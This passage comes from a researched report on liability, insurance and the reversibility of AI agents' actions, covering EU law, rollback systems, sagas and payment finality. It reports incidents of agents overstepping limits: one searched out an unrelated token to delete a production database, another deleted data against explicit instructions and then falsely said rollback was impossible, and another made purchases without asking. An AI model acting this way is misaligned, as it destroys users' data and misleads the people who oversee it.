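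Publicity is harder to measure. A crash has an identifiable victim and often a video, whereas a faulty software agent may spread losses across thousands of customers who never hear about one another. People probably react more strongly to the crash even when the total losses are equal, but the Cruise case can't show this because the public learned about the injury and the concealment at almost the same time.

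### Software as a product in Europe

Software makers' legal advantage is shrinking in Europe. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends strict product liability to software sold from 9 December 2026, including cloud services and AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a business.

Under the directive, people can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of "data that are not used for professional purposes". This category depends on how the data are used, so it differs from "personal data", the term news coverage sometimes uses, which in privacy law means information about an identifiable person. If a software agent deletes someone's holiday photographs or unpublished hobby novel, the owner may have a claim. A company has no claim under the directive for deleted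 customer records, even if they contain personal information.

Whether a loss can be reversed also affects the claim. According to the EU directive's recitals, people who can restore their data from a backup at no cost haven't necessarily suffered a material loss, and a purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability. If an agent pays the wrong person, its user must therefore still rely on the contract or on other national laws, much as in the United States.

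For the harms it does cover, the directive is demanding:

- A company can't limit its liability by contract, and national governments can't cap it.
- If a case is so technical that the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving a defect, a court must presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
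- A warning doesn't excuse an otherwise defective product, so a notice that the AI can make mistakes probably won't help much.

These rules also apply to robots, so the directive doesn't close the gap just by making software more expensive. It also removes a €500 deductible on property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), which matters for household robots because their typical accident is a broken cup or a scratched table. The maker can't reduce what it owes the victim when another person shares the blame. Under a similar rule, Tesla could have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation and then tried to recover McGee's share from him, though the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

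A directive generally creates no claim between private parties until national law implements it, and many governments are late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith found in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing the directive, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which it published on 27 October. Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

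The European Commission dropped a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue over careless uses of AI. Some members of the European Parliament want it back, but the Commission defended the withdrawal in October 2026, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Even the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

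### Rulings on what AI systems say and do

Courts have also begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems tell people. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), an airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

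The loss was purely financial, but the customer could recover it because he had dealt with Air Canada directly and relied on what it told him. The economic loss rule therefore protects a company that uses an agent to serve its own customers less than it protects the vendor that supplied the agent. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a single claim worth a few hundred dollars gives a company little incentive to prevent such mistakes. An airline whose chatbot made the same mistake with 10,000 customers would have a stronger incentive.

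Vendors may not always be able to leave the risk with their customers. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplied software for screening applications, because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to the company. The judge did not decide whether the claim was true.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will decide in that case whether a chatbot is a product. The claim still fits a long-standing pattern in American law, which compensates death and injury more readily than lost money.

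### Insurance

Insurance turns a rare, very large loss into a regular cost, but only if an insurer can estimate how often the loss will happen. Agility's humanoids have worked too few hours for a good estimate. If an injury costs $100,000 and a robot works 2,000 hours a year, one injury per million hours gives an expected cost of $200 per robot per year. At one per 22,000 hours, a rate that Agility's record can't yet rule out, the expected cost is about $9,000. An insurer wouldn't normally base its premium on the worst rate the evidence allows, but it would add something for the uncertainty, so a robot maker without a track record can pay more even if its robots are already safe.

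Insurers know even less about software agents, and some have tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. One exclusion applies to claims for bodily injury and property damage, so it could conceivably apply to harm caused by a robot controlled by a generative model as well as by a chatbot.

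Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. The policy might pay if a chatbot that was right 95% of the time when the insurer assessed it fell to 85%. A wrong answer alone isn't enough to trigger a payment, so a customer whose agent makes an expensive mistake while still performing at 95% may get nothing.

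Insurers worry most that many software agents could fail together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by a single AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once. Robots that share a model could also fail together, but a software company can release a faulty update to millions of customers in a day, and no maker of humanoids has nearly that many machines in use.

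## Retrying, checking and rolling back the work of software agents

A coding agent works on a copy of the software, so its mistakes usually waste little more than computing time and a reviewer's attention until the software's maker releases the update. After that, a faulty update can reach millions of customers.

### A coding task from first copy to release

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to fix the way its website calculates discounts.

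| Step | What preserves the earlier state | Who can restore it | When recovery stops being free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The user's original files | The user or the agent | It stays free, apart from the wasted work |
| Editing | A snapshot at each step | The user or the agent | After a cleanup deletes old snapshots |
| Testing and retrying | A snapshot of files and running programs | The agent's software | Once a test changes something in an outside service |
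| Review | The shared code, still unchanged | The reviewer | As soon as someone spends time reading |
| Merging | The project's version history | Anyone with permission to change the shared code | Once colleagues build on the change |
| Release to 1% of customers | The previous release | The engineers who run the site | With the first wrong charge |
| Release to everyone | The previous release | The engineers who run the site | With the first wrong charge, but the charges mount 100 times as fast |

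*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that makes the copy with Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. Each task gets its own branch (a separate line of versions) and its own folder. If the user has unfinished changes, the assistant copies those too, so that it starts from what the user sees, and it later merges only its own edits. If the project isn't in Git, the assistant edits the user's files directly, even though a bad edit is hardest to undo in a project with no version history.

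An agent's software can record edits as the agent makes them, so that they can be undone. OpenDev, the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs every file that it creates, changes or deletes through its own tools, and one command reverses the latest operation. The log doesn't cover changes made in other ways, so OpenDev also takes a hidden Git snapshot at each step that modifies files. A scheduled cleanup deletes snapshot data older than seven days.

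Testing is harder to reverse because it involves both files and running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some widely used agents reset only the files. A test server that was running before the reset keeps its old memory, which no longer matches the code on disk, so the next test may pass or fail for the wrong reason. DeltaBox therefore saves and restores files and memory together.

Even a complete snapshot covers only the machine it was taken on. According to *AgentRewind* (2026), which describes another rollback system, a rewind does not undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the discount test sends a real confirmation email, restoring the files doesn't recall it. *Planarian* (2026) proposes connecting local snapshots to databases that keep their own past versions, which would extend rollback to some remote data, but only where the remote service supports it.

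If the tests reject the fix, the agent's software restores the snapshot and the agent tries again. But the tests can also accept a fix that breaks something nobody thought to test. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that operate ordinary applications. For example, postponing a project briefing by a day should change the calendar and the team announcement but not a flight booking. The user lists what should change and what should stay the same, and a separate model checks fresh screenshots against the list, because agents often report success too early. In a benchmark of 36 tasks, this method made agents meet such requirements more often but required more computation.

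After a reviewer approves the fix, a colleague merges it into the shared code. Git can still reverse the fix by adding a new version that cancels it, but if other programmers have since edited the same lines, someone has to decide which parts to keep.

Releasing the fix to a few customers first limits the damage from mistakes that everyone missed. Say the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and the faulty fix undercharges each customer by $5. If an engineer notices after two hours, a full release would have affected about 833 orders and lost the shop about $4,200, while a release to 1% of customers would have affected about eight orders and lost about $42. The mistake might take longer to notice with so few wrong orders, but even after 20 hours the loss would be only about $417. Restoring the old code takes minutes and stops further losses, but it doesn't recover the money already lost.

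### The agent's context and the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) explains this limit by dividing an agent's state into two parts. The first is its context, the text the model works from, which includes its instructions, its reasoning and the results of its tools. The agent's software can always cut this text back to an earlier point. The second is the state of the world, meaning everything the agent has changed outside its context, and only some of those changes can be undone. Rolling back either part does not recover the computing and time already used.

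One paper sorts actions into reversible, compensable and irreversible, with an extra class for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. It then proves that a more capable agent can't avoid the consequences of an irreversible action it has already taken, such as sending an email. The proof adds little because it follows directly from the definitions of the classes, but the practical advice is sound. Developers can reduce the consequences by changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel an order or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

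They define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of the available tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo. They also wrongly infer that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with unavoidable costs. The inference fails because ρ doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with three tools for reading and one for payments has a ratio of 75%, so the formula gives at least 25 such actions in a hundred steps, yet the agent might make only one payment.

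One set of experiments tested what happens when users change their minds partway through a task. The agent went back to just before the earliest action that conflicted with the new request. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as after a full restart, which threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps.

An agent can also fail when its context doesn't match the actual state of the system. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, discusses an agent that lost a user's files because it treated a failed command as successful, and then couldn't repair the damage because it was still looking for files that didn't exist. He concludes that an agent may be a poor choice to repair its own mistakes. Whoever does the repair needs backups, older versions or a log of each operation, which somebody has to set up before the mistake.

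Coding suits agents partly because most of the work is changing files, which are easy to copy, so an agent can practise on a copy. An agent that negotiates with suppliers by email has nothing comparable to practise on.

### Transactions and sagas

Database engineers solved a version of this problem decades before agents existed. A bank transfer takes $100 from one account and adds it to another, and if the computer crashes between the two steps, the money disappears from the records. A database prevents this by treating both steps as one *transaction*, so that either both take effect or neither does, a property called atomicity. The database also keeps its records valid, gives simultaneous transactions the same result as if they had run one after another, and preserves finished transactions through a crash. It can roll back a transaction, undoing all its changes, until the transaction commits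 and the changes become final.

Guaranteeing that a slow job is atomic delays other work, because a long transaction holds on to records that others are waiting for. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions and giving up atomicity for the job as a whole. Each short transaction, *T*, has a compensating transaction, *C*, that makes up for it. If *T*<sub>5</sub> fails, the system runs *C*<sub>4</sub>, *C*<sub>3</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub>, in that order.

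Sagas fit agents well because an agent's task often involves several companies, and no single database controls both an airline's bookings and a hotel's. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Suppose the agent makes the first four bookings and then finds that the flight home has sold out. The prices and fees below are invented.

| Booking | Price | Order of cancellation | Fee |
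|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight to Berlin | $900 | Fourth | $200 |
| 2. Berlin hotel | $600 | Third | None |
| 3. Train to Cologne | $60 | Second | $60 |
| 4. Cologne hotel | $280 | First | $140 |
| 5. Flight home | Sold out | | |

The traveller gets back all but $400 of the $1,840. Cancelling in reverse order keeps the remaining bookings usable if the process stops halfway. If the agent cancelled the outbound flight first and then crashed, the traveller would have two hotel bookings but no flight to reach them.

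The order of the original bookings matters too. If the agent had tried the flight home first, it would have found the problem before spending anything. In general, it should start with the steps that are most likely to fail and cheapest to cancel. A saga's *pivot* is the step after which it can no longer be rolled back. For this trip, that might be buying a nonrefundable ticket. arc42's *saga pattern* advises that the system should be able to retry every later step until it succeeds.

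Compensation also doesn't undo effects outside the saga. While the agent held the last room in Cologne, the hotel may have turned away another guest, and cancelling the booking doesn't bring that guest back.

Chang and Geng built a system that records each step, what it depends on and how to compensate for it. They tested it on planning a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding gathering, each with and without a disruption, so it never had to cancel a real booking. In the wedding problem, an accident near Boston's airport tripled travel times at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan that sent a driver to the airport shortly after 1 p.m., although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. The revised plan changed a step that had already happened, so the plan in the model's context no longer matched the state of the world.

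Keeping a record of completed actions outside the model should prevent that mistake. But the evidence that SagaLLM does better overall is weak. Chang and Geng present individual schedules rather than success rates. They say that only their system handled the traffic alert correctly, but they also call GPT-o1's schedule feasible. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may not make these errors.

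### Undoing failed repairs

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems, the networks of computers behind large websites. Before each repair, the software records the current state and a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. One agent then carries out a plan of up to 20 commands. If the score has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise, the software reverses them, starting with the latest, and the agent tries another plan.

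This works only if every command has an undo, so the software blocks or replaces commands that don't have one. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, the software moves the file to a backup volume instead. Only one agent at a time may change anything, so an undo can't erase another agent's work.

Chen and colleagues tried three versions with the same model, GPT-4o, on 13 simulated faults:

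| Version | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undoing failed repairs | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries after undoing failed repairs | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying alone fixed one more fault, while undoing the failed repairs before retrying fixed seven more. Failed repairs apparently left the system in a worse state, which made the next attempt harder. The earlier calculations of what retries add assumed that a failed attempt did no lasting damage, and this experiment shows that the benefit of retrying depends heavily on that assumption.

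Thirteen faults are too few for exact rates, but the gap is large. The system's results on a second benchmark, where it repaired 9 of 18 faults, are less convincing. In eight of those problems, it took advantage of a quirk of the test that made the simulated fault disappear when the agent restarted the affected component, whereas real faults often come back.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the severity score is never higher after a plan finishes than before it started. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they admit is hard for some application data and outside interactions. It also doesn't limit how high the score can rise during a repair. In one of their examples, a bad plan raises the score from 15 to 30 before the software undoes it and the score returns to 15. Other agents never see this peak, but it affects customers who try to use the website in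 those minutes.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, recommends making agents' actions reversible in this way but cites only STRATUS in support.

### Paying twice after a timeout

An agent may also retry an action that has already succeeded. Suppose it asks a payment company to send a supplier $500 and gets no reply. Either the request never arrived, or the payment went through and the reply got lost. The agent may pay twice if it asks again, but the supplier may never get the money if it doesn't.

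Payment companies prevent duplicate payments with an *idempotency key*, a unique code that the customer's software attaches to each request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the company saves the result of the first request with a given key. If a second request has the same key, Stripe returns the saved result and doesn't pay again. If the second request has a different amount or recipient, Stripe returns an error. Adyen, another payment company, likewise tells customers that they can safely repeat a request with the same key if they get no response.

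This protection can expire, because Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old. Reusing a deleted key starts a new payment, so an agent that resumes a stalled task two days later could pay twice even with the right key. The saved result may also be a server error, in which case repeating the request with the same key only returns that error again.

A language model might generate a new idempotency key each time it retries a payment, in which case the payment service would not recognize the retry as a duplicate. It is safer for ordinary software to create the key once per invoice and store it outside the model's context. If the key were stored only in the context, cutting the context back to a point before the payment would erase both the key and any record that the agent had paid. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions a system called ACRFence that addresses the same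 danger by keeping a list of irreversible effects that a restored agent must not repeat.

A key only stops one payment from happening twice. It does nothing about a payment to the wrong supplier.

### How many tools have an undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tried to count how often agents' actions can be undone. They sorted 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software, into five classes:

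| Class | Meaning | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1: restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state itself, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2: compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 7.3% |
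| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of the tools only read or search. Of the 203 that change something, 57% are in R4 and only 15% in R1. If these figures are roughly right, exact undo is the exception outside coding, and the common view that software mistakes are easy to reverse comes from coding, where reversing them is unusually easy.

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with the help of AI, and they seem to err in both directions. Each tool is classed by the worst thing it could do, so a general tool for changing a database counts as irreversible even when a given change is easy to reverse. But when Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were higher. The sample contained all 31 of the R1 tools, but the review put only two tools in that class.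 Much of the disagreement was over whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could reverse it. The counts also cover tools rather than their use, so they can't show what share of an agent's actions is irreversible.

The scale puts changes to the physical world in R3, below the disclosure of information in R4. It therefore treats emailing a customer's address to a stranger as harder to undo than moving a pallet to the wrong bay. That seems right, since a robot can often move the pallet back, but the ranking is a choice of definition, not a finding about robots. The most serious class that applies decides an action's rating, so a physical action with a worse effect would be rated higher, and scalding a child would presumably be R4.

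### When undo destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether some common undo methods work. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the software tried to remove the agent's edit. One method restored the whole saved file, and another did so only if nobody had edited the file since the agent did. The third was a *three-way merge*, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to identify who changed what.

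| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Stopped without changes | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Stopped without changes | Stopped without changes |

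Each result was the same in all four test files. The files differed only in their characters and line endings, so the test shows how the methods behave but not how often people lose work. When two edits overlap, a person has to decide between them.

Git had similar problems. In ordinary cases, its usual command for undoing a commit (a saved version) restored everything the experiment measured. But if the agent had committed in the middle of merging two branches, the undo lost the markers Git uses to recognize an unfinished merge. Without them, the next commit can look like an ordinary edit and leave no record that the branches were joined. The command also steps back from the latest commit, whoever made it, so if a colleague had committed after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

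An agent created a table in a database, and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but erased the new row. A test that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery. A guard that first checked for later changes kept the row, but left the agent's table in place.

*DART* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' own workflows need saved checkpoints, but that these are not enough if later steps have committed work that should survive. Rollback becomes harder when several agents share data. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that one task may change files, a database and a web service, each of which tracks versions differently or not at all. It proposes labelling every change with the task that made it, so that the software can reverse one agent's changes without affecting another's.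 Nobody has yet shown this working across such a mix of systems.

An undo command is a weak reason to let an agent act alone, because it works only if somebody saved the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and the method preserves other people's later changes. For example, an agent that removes its own administrator rights by mistake no longer has the authority to restore the old settings, even if a log shows exactly what they were.

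Little research on agents addresses any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27, or about 6%, offered any way to roll back decisions that relied on stored information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required after that information had become corrupted. The survey specifically searched for work on rollback and related safeguards, so the share in the whole field may be even lower. Some of the systems described above appeared later in 2026, but a company that needs a value of *q* for its own agent will usually have to measure it.

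## Payments, deletions and sent messages

Payments, deletions and messages are hard to undo for different reasons. After a wrong payment, the sender knows what the balances were before but no longer controls the money. After a deletion, the owner may fully control the database but have no copy of the data to restore. A message that reveals a secret is even harder to undo, because nobody can make the recipient forget the secret.

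### Payments

A payment is *final* once the sender can't take it back without someone else's consent. Each payment system has its own rules on when this happens. The table gives the American rules, except for Bitcoin, which has no national rules.

| Method | When the sender loses control | How the money can come back |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit card | 60 days after the statement that shows the charge, or later under some card networks' rules | The bank upholds a dispute |
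| ACH, the network used for payroll and direct debits | Five banking days after settlement, for duplicates, wrong amounts and wrong recipients | The sender's bank reverses the payment, if the money is still there |
| Bank wire | When the recipient's bank accepts it, often within minutes | The recipient's bank agrees to cancel, or a court orders repayment |
| Instant transfer | Within seconds | The recipient agrees to return it |
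| Bitcoin | About an hour, for practical purposes | The recipient sends it back |

Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, gives credit card holders 60 days to dispute a charge they didn't authorize, a wrong amount or goods that never arrived. The bank then has at most 90 days to settle the dispute. If the cardholder wins, the bank usually takes the money back from the merchant. A card payment is compensable rather than reversible, because returning the money doesn't bring back goods the merchant may already have shipped.

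It is less clear whether these rules protect someone whose own agent made the mistake. Regulation Z defines unauthorized use as use by a person who had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who gives an agent a card number has arguably given it authority, so the bank may treat the purchase as valid.

The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported such a purchase in February 2025. He had asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find a cheap dozen eggs for delivery, and it bought some through his grocery account for $31.43, including fees and a tip, without asking him first. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had fallen short. Fowler could have disputed the charge, but the shop could have answered that it delivered what his account had ordered. The loss was small and the payment method was the easiest in the table to reverse, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when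 an agent sends a large wire transfer.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, governs most American wire transfers. The Federal Reserve's Regulation J applies it to Fedwire, the Fed's own transfer system. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a wire, the sender can cancel it only if that bank agrees or the transfer system's rules allow it. Even with agreement, Article 4A limits cancellation to unauthorized payments and three kinds of mistake: a duplicate payment, a payment to someone who wasn't owed it, or a payment that was too large. The recipient's bank may also rely on the account number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number identify different people. An agent that enters the right supplier's name but the wrong account number can therefore pay the wrong person.

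In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent nearly $900 million, mostly its own money, even though three people had approved the payment. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and in February 2021 a federal judge ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022. Citibank could get the money back only because it knew who the recipients were and could spend two years suing them. A small company whose agent pays a fraudster may not be able to identify the recipient or sustain a long lawsuit.

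Instant transfers leave even less time. The Clearing House, which runs the American RTP network, doesn't let a bank revoke a payment it has submitted. The bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient can refuse. The limit on one payment has been $10 million since February 2025. In the euro area, instant transfers must arrive within ten seconds. Since October 2025, banks there have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before the customer confirms the transfer. Irreversible actions need quick checks like this, although this one can't detect that the agent chose the wrong supplier.

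A Bitcoin payment is a signed message that computers on the network add to a shared record, in blocks that arrive about every ten minutes. Each block builds on the one before, so changing an old payment means redoing the computing work for its block and every later one, faster than the rest of the network adds new blocks. In his 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, Satoshi Nakamoto calculated that someone with 10% of the network's computing power has about a 0.02% chance of replacing a payment that is six blocks deep. A user who has made a mistake has far less computing power than that. Bitcoin addresses include a check that catches most typing errors, but a correctly typed address can still belong to the wrong person, or to nobody. By contrast, the companies behind the largest dollar-backed tokens can freeze them.

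Some payments are final in order to protect recipients. A car dealer can hand over the keys once a wire arrives, whereas a buyer who paid by card could still dispute the charge weeks later. Letting careless senders easily reverse their payments would expose recipients to the same risk, so better technology alone won't make payments reversible.

A developer can still choose an agent's payment method. The payment agent in the earlier break-even table recovered half of its mistakes and could fail on up to 0.5% of its payments and still break even. If it used cards and recovered 95%, the limit would rise to 4.4%. If it used Bitcoin and recovered only 5%, the limit would fall to 0.26%. These recovery rates are illustrative, but they make the acceptable failure rate about 17 times higher with cards than with Bitcoin.

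### Deletions and backups

A deletion becomes final when the last copy disappears. Companies keep backups for this reason, but many backups protect mainly against broken equipment. Suppose a disk has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and its backup, in another building, has the same chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both disks fail in the same year is 0.01%. That calculation doesn't apply to an agent with a *credential*, such as a password or an access token, that can delete both copies, because one mistaken command can destroy them wherever they are stored.

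On Friday, 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The database held customers' reservations. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers from Railway, a cloud company.

The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk that holds a database. It searched for a token that would let it do so, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single command, which deleted the production volume. Crane says this took nine seconds and that Railway's system required no confirmation.

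When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because it is new text and not a log of the model's reasoning. The action itself isn't in doubt, because Crane and Railway both published the command.

They also agree that the credential was a Railway token, which Crane had created to add and remove web addresses. Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the user's account. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) wrongly describes it as a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The introduction to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then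 Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly names Anthropic as Cursor's operator. Anthropic supplied the model, and Anysphere made Cursor, the tool that let the model run commands.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Crane could have used a less powerful token. Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which could also be limited to one environment, such as staging. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. If his description is right, a token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. But Crane wanted a token that could only manage web addresses, and the tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where commands can run rather than which commands are allowed.

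The backups seemed to disappear with the database. Railway's customers could schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups, according to Railway's *Backups*, but Crane found a warning elsewhere in the documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

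Railway then recovered the data. Crane wrote in a post dated 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him about the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the post. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got everything back. Crane's statement that three months of reservations were gone predates the recovery, so quoting it alone greatly overstates the permanent loss. But the recovery couldn't undo the disruption to the rental companies on Saturday.

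Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any. He says the command made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, which suggests that they may not all have been destroyed. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* attributes PocketOS's survival to Railway keeping a copy the agent couldn't reach. The agent's token had full power over the customer's account but none over Railway's disaster backups.

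Other customers couldn't count on the same recovery. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked about a volume deleted by the same kind of command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Crane's deletion also looked permanent at first. The publicity around his complaint may have encouraged Railway to look harder, but Railway hasn't said so.

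The rescue also depended on the kind of deletion. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased the contents of a database but left its volume in place. The customer asked Railway to check for the kind of copy that saved PocketOS. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard was for deleted volumes. Both deletions remove the same kind of data, but a company that protects volumes may not notice when a valid command empties the database on one.

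Within days, Railway extended to programs the 48-hour delay that already let customers undo a volume deletion made through its website (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have saved his database. It wouldn't help a company that noticed the loss more than 48 hours later, or one whose agent could also cancel the delay. A copy under a separate account, with a credential the agent never sees, covers both cases.

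### Other reported deletions

The outcome of most of the better-documented losses depended on delayed deletion and separate copies. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's production database after he had told it to change nothing. Vanlightly recounts that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, the deletion would have become permanent when the saved copy expired.

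William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor, asked a Claude agent to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files through the storage service Dropbox, which keeps deleted files for a while, and published the story as a warning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

Deleted data can't always be fully recovered. Antipov (2026) reported on a Russian security news site that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

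A widely repeated story from October 2026 about an AI agent deleting a TV season may not have involved an agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays a claim from the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an agent had erased the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had let an agent into its server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, thought the broadcaster's first denial did not entirely rule out AI involvement. Neither side has published a log showing how the season was deleted.

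No one disputes that the edit was lost. The backup failed, but the raw footage survived, so the deletion could be compensated for by editing the whole season again, which meant moving the premiere from November to 2027.

The evidence is even weaker for a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the claim to a Reddit post that its author has since removed.

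These stories cannot be used to estimate *q*, the chance of recovery, because people publicize dramatic losses and surprising rescues but say little about a file that an agent deleted and they restored a minute later. A company may also prefer not to disclose a permanent loss.

### Messages and disclosure

Email programs offer two kinds of undo. Gmail's "Undo Send" delays sending by up to 30 seconds so the user can cancel the message. Microsoft Outlook can recall a message after delivery, but only within the same organization. If the recipient has already read, copied or acted on the message, recalling it doesn't undo that.

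Some messages do little harm once the sender corrects them. If an agent tells 500 customers that a shop opens at 8 when it opens at 9, a second email fixes most of the problem, though a few people may still turn up early. But an agent that accepts a supplier's offer by mistake may have made a binding contract, which the company can leave only if the supplier agrees or the law allows it.

Disclosing private information is harder to correct than deleting it, because a backup can restore deleted data but can't take back what someone else has received. Each additional backup makes permanent deletion less likely, but it also gives an agent or a thief another place to leak the data from.

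How much the owner can do afterwards depends on the information:

| Disclosed information | Possible remedy | What the remedy leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
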